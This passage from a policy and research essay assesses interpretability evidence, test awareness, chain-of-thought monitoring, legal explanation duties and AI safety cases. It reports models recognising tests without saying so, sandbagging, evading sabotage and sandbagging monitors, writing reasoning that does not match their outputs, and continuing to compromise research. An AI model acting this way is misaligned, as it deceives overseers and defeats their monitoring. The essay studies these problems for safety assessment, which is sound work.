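That wording goes beyond what the researchers measured, which was activity in features they had labelled as concerning concealment or wrongdoing. These features might also become active when a model merely reads about concealment, or considers a rule without breaking it. The evidence is more persuasive when the features become active at the moment of the disguised request, but it still depends on the accuracy of the labels.

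Internal evidence has been particularly useful for questioning good test results. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that a model had recognised a test when it wrote nothing about being tested:

| Setting | Share with signs of unspoken test awareness |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% of problems |
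| Real conversations from users who had opted in | Less than 1% |

The low figure for real conversations is an important control because it shows that the tool doesn't report suspicion everywhere. But it can't fully establish what the tool detects. Tests tend to look artificial, and an explanation could reflect the artificial details of a prompt even if the model concluded nothing from them.

Anthropic can go beyond such correlations by changing a model's internal state. When it suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, deceptive behaviour increased. This is stronger evidence that the representation affects behaviour, though the change could also have disturbed other things. Anthropic described the result as moderately concerning and released the model in April 2026.

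According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model wrote less often than its predecessor about being tested. This would normally count as an improvement, but further internal and external analysis suggested that the model could often recognise a test without saying so. A regulator who saw only how often the model mentioned being tested would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

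Most of these findings are unwelcome to the company that published them, which makes them more credible than reassuring results would be. The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's honesty about its limits but argues that some of its conclusions are too confident. One reason is that the evaluator models come largely from the same family as the model they assess, so they may share its blind spots.

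### Written reasoning as another window

Reading a model's chain of thought sometimes reveals things that its answer hides. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to continue work that already contained small attempts to compromise research, an early version continued the attempts in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that when Mythos Preview continued the attempts, it was much more likely than the other models to produce outputs that did not match its written reasoning, which a monitor that read both could notice.

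Reading a model's chain of thought works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. One test is to add something to a prompt, such as a patient's opinion about her diagnosis, and see whether the answers shift. If they do, a second model reads the chain of thought and tries to tell whether the addition influenced the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a failure of this method on health questions, where a patient's opinion changed the distribution of Astra's answers but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale.

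In OpenAI's tests, Astra's chain of thought was less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so, and left out evidence that a monitor would need. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at greater length. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But in one test, Astra scored better only because it hid confidential figures more clumsily.

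OpenAI also measured how well each model could shape its reasoning on request. The instructions included avoiding certain words or thinking about something unrelated to the question. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (roughly, word fragments), the models complied at very different rates:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
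| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, Astra was asked which official had been called the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything other than the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The question was easy enough to answer without written reasoning, so the example doesn't show that Astra can hide a long calculation. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. But Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could, which leaves monitors less to read.

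When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests without getting caught, it evaded even monitors designed to detect sandbagging. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. In one set of tests, a specialised monitor with access to the full record of the model's actions and reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage. Researchers had mostly told the model to hide, so these results measure its ability to do so, not how often it would hide unprompted.

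In OpenAI's other tests, Astra misbehaved less than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra also mentioned the possibility of a test more often in its reasoning, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for three days, found still higher rates of such mentions. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

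OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in Astra's architecture did not cause the model's greater control over its reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports a separate concern among outside experts about Astra's use of looped Transformers, an architecture that lets a model do more computation internally before it writes anything. Several experts feared mainly that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

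In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says the results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. It is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative. OpenAI had relied more publicly than any other company on written reasoning, and it is now turning towards internal evidence, which other research shows is still limited.

### Finding a problem and ruling one out

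An inspector who finds signs of a hidden objective can test them by writing new prompts and checking whether the model behaves as it would if it had that objective. One well-confirmed case is enough to show that the problem exists, even if her method misses most other cases.

An inspector who finds nothing has no comparable check. The model may have no hidden objective, or she may have used the wrong method, looked in the wrong layer or tried the wrong prompts. How strongly her result suggests that there is no hidden objective depends on how often the method finds one when it exists.

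Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and her method finds one 15% of the time when it exists and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.5), or about 46%. The same result from a method that finds 99% of hidden objectives would lower it to about 1%. But nobody knows a method's success rate for objectives that arise naturally, because researchers have no collection of confirmed cases to test against.

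*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues against treating interpretability as a route to highly reliable safeguards. A main reason is that researchers could look for the internal mechanisms of deception and still not know whether they had missed some. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. He adds that current tools make errors, that researchers have no ground truth for measuring their progress, and that models seem to contain a long tail of messy special-purpose rules alongside their cleaner structure. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to make its computations hard for known tools to read.

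Nanda thinks neither interpretability nor behavioural methods will provide high reliability for systems far more capable than people without a major breakthrough. He recommends interpretability as one layer among several, because even an unreliable method is useful if it fails in different cases from the others. He is less certain about the long term, since large numbers of AI researchers might make discoveries he can't predict.

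One reply to Nanda is that really understanding 99.9% of a model might be enough, because researchers could then run only the part they understood and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another participant objected that existing explanations account for at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. Nanda added that a reconstruction can carry over behaviour nobody has understood, and that many individually sensible rules might combine in unexpected ways. His main doubt was whether anyone could reach 99.9%. The reply describes a worthwhile goal, but it doesn't support claims about current models.

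A more practical objection to the comparison with behavioural methods is that asking a model about its goals might work well in a laboratory but badly on a commercial product. Companies train their models to appear friendly and helpful far more heavily than academics train test models, so internal evidence could have the advantage on commercial products. Researchers who work on AI control answered that they already assume such questioning will fail and prefer to show that a model is unable to cause harm.

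### Why a planted problem may not resemble a real one

Researchers plant problems in models so that they know the right answer when they score a method. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their models may be easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour emerged gradually. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal representations. A goal that developed over months of varied training could be spread more widely and come from no single set of documents.

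How researchers plant the behaviour also affects the results. In the 56-model comparison, average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. A developer who tested a tool only on models trained the easiest way would greatly overestimate how well it works.

Planting a hidden rule in a model can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. The training had made the models worse at conversation and made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from the original model's. They retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens, an interpretability tool that reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were about to become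 words, improved most at finding the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

A similar pattern appeared in 19 small models with harmless planted quirks. The closer a model stayed to the original in general knowledge, the better the logit lens revealed its quirk, with a correlation of 0.76. But some training methods also left obvious traces in the activations, which would make a tool look more effective than it is. These are correlations in models with only one or two billion parameters, so they may not hold for a frontier model. They still suggest that nobody can correct a tool's published success rate simply by lowering it.

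### Which claims can current methods support?

The ratings below are based on the best current evidence and apply if the inspector has the access each method needs. "Weakly supported" means that a method has worked in some tests, but its reliability on a new frontier model is unknown.

| Claim about a model | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It has a particular dangerous capability | Supported | A successful behavioural test is enough |
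| Its activations contain certain information | Supported | A probe can show this on new labelled examples, though the model may not use the information |
| An internal state affects its behaviour in a tested case | Supported | Researchers can change the state and observe the result, but may disturb other things |
| It recognised a test without writing so | Weakly supported | Several internal methods suggest this, but their labels and explanations can be wrong |
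| A particular response is deceptive | Weakly supported | Probes do well on staged deception, but false alarms could outnumber real cases |
| It has a particular hidden objective | Weakly supported | Auditors have found planted objectives; a new finding needs confirmation from behaviour |
| Its written reasoning includes what determined its answer | Weakly supported | This varies by task and model, and short chains of thought often omit evidence |
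| It lacks a dangerous capability | Weakly supported | Poor test results may reflect sandbagging, which neither outputs nor written reasoning always reveal |
| It has no hidden objective | Unsupported | Audits often miss objectives that are known to exist |
| It will not deceive its overseers in new situations | Unsupported | No method has a known detection rate for deception that arose naturally |

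## What would be lost without these requirements?

If the law did not require explanations, people would often have to contest automated decisions without knowing what to object to. Regulators without evidence from inside frontier models would have to rely on behavioural tests, which many models can recognise as tests. Both are good reasons to keep the requirements, but only the first does much to answer the criticism that they create false assurance. Supporters also hope that strict rules will push developers to invent better methods, though there is little evidence that this has happened.

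### Do people need an explanation to contest a decision?

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authorities relied on a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Some wrongly accused families went bankrupt. When victims challenged the system, officials told them they couldn't access the algorithm's inputs, so the families could not point out errors in them.

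Górski defends a broad right to explanation as protection against this kind of opacity. He cites a 2022 case in which the EU's Court of Justice acknowledged that AI can make the reasons for a decision impossible to trace, and so deprive people of their right to an effective remedy. An explanation can help in court even if it gives the applicant nothing she can change. For example, if she learns that the model would have approved her at 50 or younger, she can use that as evidence of age discrimination.

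Such evidence is most useful if the law limits what the lender may consider. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess borrowers on relevant and accurate information about their finances. It also entitles consumers to an explanation of the logic and effects of any automated processing, which is why Górski thinks Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply to consumer credit. An applicant who discovers that the lender scored her social-media contacts would have a clear objection under the directive.

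Even an incomplete explanation can expose a mistake. If a bank refuses people who have both a missed payment and a short credit history, a letter that names only the missed payment can still lead an applicant to a clerical error in her payment record. The letter won't help her if the error is in the length of her credit history, which it leaves out.

She could find the error without any explanation if the bank sent her all the data it had used. Unlike with a letter of reasons, the bank couldn't steer her away from the error by its choice of explanation method. But some US car lenders' models used more than a thousand variables, and few applicants could check them all. She could start with a short list of reasons and use the full data to keep looking if the list was wrong.

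Human review is another way to contest a decision. A loan officer can review an applicant's circumstances and overturn a refusal without knowing how the model reached its score. However, the officer may defer to the score. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). An applicant who can say what the model got wrong gives the officer a reason not to defer.

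Górski also wants lenders to give a legal justification, which need not be technical. But on its own it would be easy to abuse, because a bank could cite an applicant's debt when the model had rejected her because of her postcode. She needs a truthful account of what information the model used to be able to discover this.

### Can a rule force developers to invent better methods?

Laws sometimes require what isn't yet technically possible, in the hope that companies will develop the technology. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts in car emissions that manufacturers didn't yet know how to achieve, and it helped make the catalytic converter standard equipment. A duty to explain opaque models might similarly lead companies to develop better explanations or choose interpretable models.

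The evidence for this is weak. Górski cites research that linked banks' internal rules on explainability to the law. He contrasts this with a survey on AI in legal practice, where effectiveness mattered more than explanation, and attributes the difference to the lack of a legal duty. But banks and law firms differ in many other ways, and convenience may explain the banks' preference for simple algorithms.

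Explanation duties may also have influenced what researchers study. US lenders have had to give applicants reasons for their decisions for decades, and researchers have designed both readable models and explanation methods specifically for credit decisions. Several of these models came from the FICO challenge. But lending also offers commercial rewards and convenient data, so the law may not be the main cause.

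Under car emissions rules, regulators could measure a car's exhaust and check whether it met the limit. No explanation duty sets a comparable test of faithfulness, so a company can comply with the methods it already has. South Korea's duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, which removes much of the pressure to develop better methods. The EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late, and companies may now expect further delays if they aren't ready.

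No law requires developers of frontier models to use interpretability, so none has tried to force progress in it. Seth and Sankarapu argue that research at the largest laboratories other than Anthropic moved away from ambitious interpretability even as governments adopted more AI rules. They also see a retreat by public institutions, citing Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute and the change in emphasis at international summits from "Safety" to "Impact". AI Forge, launched in June 2026, a month after their paper, complicates that account, although it imposes no duty on developers.

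### What can't a clean test record show?

Suppose one model has a hidden objective but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and another has no such objective. If the first model recognises every test, their test results will be identical. An inspector who thought there was a 50% chance that a model had a hidden objective should therefore still think so after a thousand clean tests.

Seth and Sankarapu build their May 2026 position paper on this argument. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, set limits on its bias or measure its robustness, but they reject such tests as sufficient evidence that a model has no hidden objective or tendency to deceive.

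The argument is conclusive only if the concealment is perfect. Suppose the model mistakes 5% of tests for real use and reveals its objective in half of those. A hundred independent tests would then catch it about 92% of the time, and passing them all would lower the inspector's estimate of the probability that the model is hiding an objective from 50% to about 7%. In practice, tests are rarely independent. If all hundred feature the same kind of invented company, a model that recognizes one as a test may recognize them all. The inspector also doesn't know how often a real model would mistake a test for real use.

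One objection is that regulators already accept probabilistic evidence from tests of aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they must withstand. An aircraft wing also can't recognise a test and behave differently.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu listed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments to compare what governments ask for with what outsiders can check. They count 17 as new since 2019. The other four are for comparison: an OECD recommendation, a UN resolution, companies' voluntary safety frameworks, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

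They assign each instrument two levels of access. A is the level that its accepted evidence implicitly assumes, and V is the level that independent evaluators can currently get. From lowest to highest, the levels are:

1. behavioural access
2. documents about the model
3. partial access to internals
4. full access to the weights and training
5. access through state authority

The audit gap is the range of levels from V up to A. It has no numerical size because the scale only ranks the levels.

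V is the highest level of access that evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. An instrument is green if V is at least as high as A, amber if secure, contractually limited access could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators don't have at scale.

| Instrument | Access that its evidence assumes | Rating |
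|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 16 and 43 (high-risk systems) | Documents, with some access to internals | Red |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (frontier models) | Behavioural and documents | Amber |
| California's SB 53 | Behavioural and documents | Red |
| Singapore's framework for generative AI and AI Verify toolkit | Behavioural | Green and amber |

Singapore has the best rating because its toolkit tests specific properties, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs, and outsiders can repeat those tests. The amber part of its rating covers hidden objectives and deception, which the toolkit doesn't measure.

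Seth and Sankarapu propose that laws state what behavioural evidence can and can't establish, and treat claims about testable properties separately from claims that a hidden property is absent. They also propose a voluntary pilot to add evidence from models' internals. They concede that this evidence could also create fragile assurance, and say that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask for.

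### How much of the coding is judgement?

The ratings depend heavily on judgement. Article 55 and SB 53 assume the same access, yet one is amber and the other red. NIST's risk framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention assume only behavioural access, which evaluators already have, so the stated rule would make them green. Seth and Sankarapu rate them amber. They seem to judge whether the evidence could rule out hidden objectives, even where an instrument doesn't require this.

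Seth and Sankarapu rate California's SB 53 red because they think it requires "absence of hidden objectives", which behavioural tests and documents can't verify. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains no such requirement. It requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control, and to publish summaries of the results. A developer could comply while openly stating that it can't rule out a hidden objective.

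California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general can seek in court. A California State Assembly analysis lists a cut in the maximum from $10 million among the changes to the bill. Seth and Sankarapu also say, incorrectly, that California dropped civil penalties when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, but they are right that SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit before release.

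They acknowledge that the coding is partly a view of what evaluators ought to be able to do, and that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary texts. They report that their overall finding holds if they change the five most contestable amber ratings, but that check keeps the assumption that these instruments call for proof about hidden properties, which is the main point in dispute. Among smaller errors, they appear to count SB 1047 twice in their red ratings, and they include a 2017 strategy from the United Arab Emirates among the instruments issued after 2019.

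Seth and Sankarapu also have a commercial interest in the subject. They work for Lexsi Labs, which JM Financial Services' *Lexsi Labs by Aurionpro launches Orion-MSP and TabTune* (2025) identifies as the former AryaXAI Alignment Labs. Sankarapu heads another Aurionpro company, Arya.ai, which sells the AryaXAI platform. The platform includes SHAP and LIME and, according to siliconindia's *Aurionpro's Arya.ai Unveils AryaXAI to Enhance AI Transparency and Safety*, simplifies compliance and audits. Rules that gave more weight to explanations could bring Arya.ai more customers. But the paper criticises some explanation methods like those the platform offers, and its argument about clean test records doesn't depend on who makes it.

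That argument also doesn't depend on the inventory, which was meant to show that governments already demand proof that hidden properties are absent. The inventory doesn't show this, because several of the instruments require only a documented process, as Seth and Sankarapu partly concede.

### How well do models recognise tests?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one. One question was whether the interaction was meant to get a useful result or to evaluate the model.

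The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, so the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate a test as more test-like than a real conversation about 89% of the time. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, each company's newest did best. For example, Google's score rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Later models, which the study didn't cover, may do better.

Some of this apparent skill may be a response to writing style. All the models that Li and colleagues compared rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The public conversations in the study may also differ from a company's real traffic. On the other hand, a model could hide its ability by deliberately answering the questions badly, and the study didn't test for this.

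Li and colleagues measured what models can recognise when asked, not whether they notice tests unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for unprompted signs of test recognition in six smaller open models. Probes of the models' activations could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at most 6.1% of any model's outputs contained even a weak hint that it recognised a test. Probe scores were almost unrelated to whether an output contained a hint, so reading a model's text would be a poor way to find out what its activations represent.

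The test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats, so the probes might have partly detected differences in subject or style. Heidari and colleagues partly addressed this by building the probes from pairs of prompts that mentioned either a real user or an AI evaluator. They also found that pushing a model's activations towards the "evaluator" side generally made it mention tests more often.

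Like Anthropic's experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier one on Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. The Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted by thezvi, reports that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions but changed other behaviour little. Anthropic suggests that the model may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case it would also run this check in real use. Behavioural tests alone could not have produced this evidence, so it supports giving evaluators white-box access.

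The problem already affects safety assessments. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a formal verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did.

Regulators also can't take much comfort from tests that models fail to recognise. A model with a hidden objective could behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested, and misbehave only when it was almost certain that a situation was real. Even a model with a fairly modest AUROC for distinguishing tests from real use might be able to do this.

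### Which defences answer the charge of false assurance?

That explanations help people contest decisions is a good reply to the charge of false assurance when the recipient can check what she is told. An applicant who treats the bank's reasons as claims to dispute is not falsely reassured by them, and a wrong reason may help her case if she can compare it with her file. If she can't check the reasons and believes them anyway, they may mislead her.

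A strict rule could create false assurance even if it eventually led to better interpretability methods. It would apply before those methods existed, when people would be most likely to mistake compliance for understanding.

The argument about hidden objectives shows only that behavioural testing also has faults. Inspecting a model's internals may reveal problems that tests miss, but it often misses them too. Seth and Sankarapu's proposal to write the limits of behavioural evidence into law is a better answer to false assurance, because it would lower people's confidence to match the evidence. The same limits should apply to evidence from a model's internals.

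## How much weight should interpretability evidence carry in a safety case?

A reassuring interpretability result should carry little weight until someone has shown that the method works on similar models. A warning from the same method should carry more weight, because doubts about the method weaken a warning much less than they weaken a reassurance.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", for instance that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The scope states who will use the system, with which safeguards and for how long. The evidence consists of test results, expert judgements and records. The argument explains why this evidence shows that the developer has met the objective, starting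 from the assumption that the system is unsafe. The developer usually writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator makes the decision.

Suppose a company wants to let a model work on the company's code and servers. The company's main claim is that the model won't sabotage its safety research. It supports this with two narrower claims, that the model has no hidden objective and that monitors would stop any sabotage in time.

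Interpretability evidence can support the claim that a model has no hidden objective or the claim that the company's monitors would catch it misbehaving. A deception probe that flagged nothing before release would be evidence for the first claim. The company could also run the probe as a monitor while the model is in use. A red team can test the monitors by training a copy of the model to evade them, which gives the company some idea of how often they fail. The company has no similar way to test the claim about hidden objectives, because nobody knows whether the model has one.

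In both cases, the defeater is that the probe learned from staged deception and may miss real deception. The company has to answer this doubt or record it as a remaining risk that a named person accepts.

### What researchers expected in 2024

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments into four kinds, illustrated by a diamond that a robber might steal. Someone could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for its safety (deference). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to begin with inability arguments and move on to the others as models become more capable.

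They rated 16 specific arguments, including these:

| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability to more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability, from tests of dangerous capabilities | Moderate to strong | Strong | Weak |
| Control, from monitoring written reasoning | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Control, from interpretability | Weak to moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Trustworthiness, from interpretability | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

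An argument has "strong" maximum strength if it could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level by itself. An argument with "moderate" maximum strength needs others of similar strength to do so. An argument has "weak" practicality if it depends on research breakthroughs.

Clymer and colleagues gave interpretability a higher strength rating when it supports control, the claim that a model can't carry out a dangerous plan without the tools detecting it. They gave it a lower rating when it supports trustworthiness, which requires showing that the model isn't merely pretending to be safe, because the practical versions of that argument would not be strong. They also doubted that the control argument could be made strong in practice, because it requires showing that no dangerous reasoning takes place anywhere in the model, and the tools may not capture enough detail to establish that.

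Buhl and colleagues also expected the first cases to argue inability. They thought later cases might "increasingly need to rely on a mechanistic understanding", because capable models could change their behaviour to pass tests. But they added that even developers lacked this understanding and that it was unclear whether interpretability research would provide it.

Events since then have made it harder to argue that models are unable to cause serious harm. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. It also found that current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon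 models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured, so the company paused access.

Written reasoning, which Clymer and colleagues ranked among the most promising sources of evidence, has also become less informative in OpenAI's newest model. All this increases the need for evidence from inside models but doesn't make that evidence more reliable. Probes and audits have mostly succeeded on staged or planted problems, so the 2024 rating of weak to moderate practicality still seems about right.

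### Anthropic's sketch of an interpretability case

In 2024, Anthropic published a sketch of a safety case built mainly on interpretability. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* identifies the author as Roger Grosse and notes his many disclaimers that it is not an official plan. The sketch concerns a hypothetical model that may be able to cause a catastrophe, sabotage its developer's work, hide its abilities during tests and undermine oversight. The developers would proceed as follows:

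1. They train sparse autoencoders on every layer of the model and look for features related to deception, secret agendas and harmful plans.
2. They separate features of moderate concern, such as deception, from those of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan.
3. They monitor these features while people use the model. A feature of high concern ends the session, and if such features activate more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.
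4. They tell the model that a test is either a test or unmonitored real use, and alter its activations so that it believes them. A model that was hiding its abilities should score higher when it believes the use is real.
5. They try the method on three models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The features should activate every time these models misbehave, and switching them off should stop the misbehaviour.

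The case depends on several assumptions. The developers must never use the features in training, because the model could learn to avoid activating them. The model must also be unable to work out by itself how to disguise its activations. Finally, the three test models must represent the most plausible kinds of dangerous AI. This assumption is the hardest to defend, because planted misbehaviour may be easier to find than misbehaviour that arises naturally. The sketch's experimental results are hypothetical and deliberately optimistic. Even so, Grosse doesn't think the sketch fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

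Goldowsky-Dill, who worked on the deception probes described earlier, asks how developers would find the features of high concern. These features must almost never activate in ordinary use, or developers would have to withdraw the model, but current automatic labelling methods need examples of a feature activating. Grosse's sketch offers a partial answer, which is to instruct or steer the model to misbehave and see which features activate. Developers would then learn what harmful intent looks like from staged examples and would still have to show that real intent looks the same.

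### How doubts add up

Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is one way to judge a whole safety case. It aims for a case that leaves no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an argument that a model lacks the ability to pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

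They distinguish the risk stated in a claim from confidence in the claim. A forecaster who is wrong one time in 20 deserves 95% confidence, whatever the forecast. Similarly, even if a safety case claims that the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in a million, a decision-maker still needs to know how likely the case is to be right.

Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyber argument with seven components, all of which had to hold. They combined the confidence in each component in two ways:

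- The product method multiplies the confidence in each component, assuming that they are independent. With 99.3% in each, the result is 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95.
- The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. The result is 1 − 7 × 0.007 ≈ 0.95. This is a lower limit, which holds even if the components are related.

They therefore needed 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% for the fragment. Suppose one component was a probe result that warranted only 80% confidence. By the product method, confidence in the fragment would fall to about 77%, even with 99.3% confidence in every other component. A complete safety case would have many more components, and Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence in all of them to be very difficult to reach, especially for those that involve uncertain future events.

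A safety case can tolerate weaker evidence if several different arguments support the same claim. Two arguments that each have a 20% chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, will both fail only 4% of the time. A probe would be more useful as support for one of these arguments than as evidence that the whole case depends on.

Someone still has to supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, which collects estimates from a panel of experts, but used language models as the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though similar models could all make the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence is difficult to quantify, but that trying to do so can improve the safety case.

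### The review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind has published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company argues that to cause such harm, a model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. Tests suggested that Gemini didn't have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's tendency to look for evidence that it is safe.

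In one part of the review, the reviewers judged whether the test results would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. They considered whether the tests represented the ability in question, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether it would also fail in real use. They then chose one of five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

The results moderately confirmed that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked such stealth in real use. The grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

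The reviewers didn't publish numerical estimates in their main analysis because they thought the numbers would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two people who did the weighing valued having to look at the evidence from different angles, but found the outputs "not directly useful". They still recommend the exercise to reviewers who have time.

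A more concrete objection is that an AI system with access to security software updates might cause severe harm without exceptional stealth, however badly it did on DeepMind's tests. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, without anyone needing to hide anything.

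The reviewers also found that the case did not define severe harm or specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. They had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to make a deployment decision or meant it as exploratory research. They applied the standards for a deployment decision, which may be too harsh if the case was exploratory. They praised the clarity of the argument and attributed its gaps to the current state of the field.

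One criticism was that DeepMind hadn't proved that Gemini wasn't sandbagging. Evidence from the model's internals might have helped. But like DeepMind's tests, a probe tested on staged deception would support a narrow claim better than a claim about real use. The probe also couldn't have answered the CrowdStrike objection, because an accident involves no deceptive reasoning to detect.

### What is a clean probe result worth?

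Invented numbers can also illustrate the reviewers' question of whether evidence is more likely if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. A probe flags 95% of models that have one and 1% of models that don't, and it doesn't flag this model.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a hidden objective, and the probe would miss 5 of them. Of the other 900, it would correctly pass 891. That makes 896 clean results, of which 5 are wrong, so a clean result lowers the chance that this model has a hidden objective from 10% to about 0.6%.

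This assumes that the probe works as well on the new model as on the models its developers tested. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it doesn't transfer, in which case it flags 1% of models whether or not they have a hidden objective. If the model does have one, the chance of a clean result is now

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.426.

If it doesn't, the chance is still 0.99. The probability of a hidden objective after a clean result is therefore

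(0.1 × 0.426) / (0.1 × 0.426 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.046,

or about 4.6%. That is roughly eight times the first answer, although the probe and its result are the same.

A more sensitive probe would barely help. The odds of a hidden objective start at 1 to 9, and the clean result divides them by 0.99 / 0.426, or about 2.3. If the probe caught every hidden objective whenever it transferred, a clean result would divide the odds by

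0.99 / (0.4 × 0.99) = 1 / 0.4 = 2.5.

Even a perfect catch rate would leave the probability after a clean result at about 4.3%. If the chance that the probe doesn't transfer fell from 40% to 10%, that probability would drop to about 1.6%, even with the original catch rate of 95%.

The 40% chance of failure should apply to models that have a hidden objective, because those are the ones the probe must not miss. If natural objectives are harder to read than planted ones, the chance of failure for those models might be 80%. A clean result would then lower the probability of a hidden objective only from 10% to about 8.3%.

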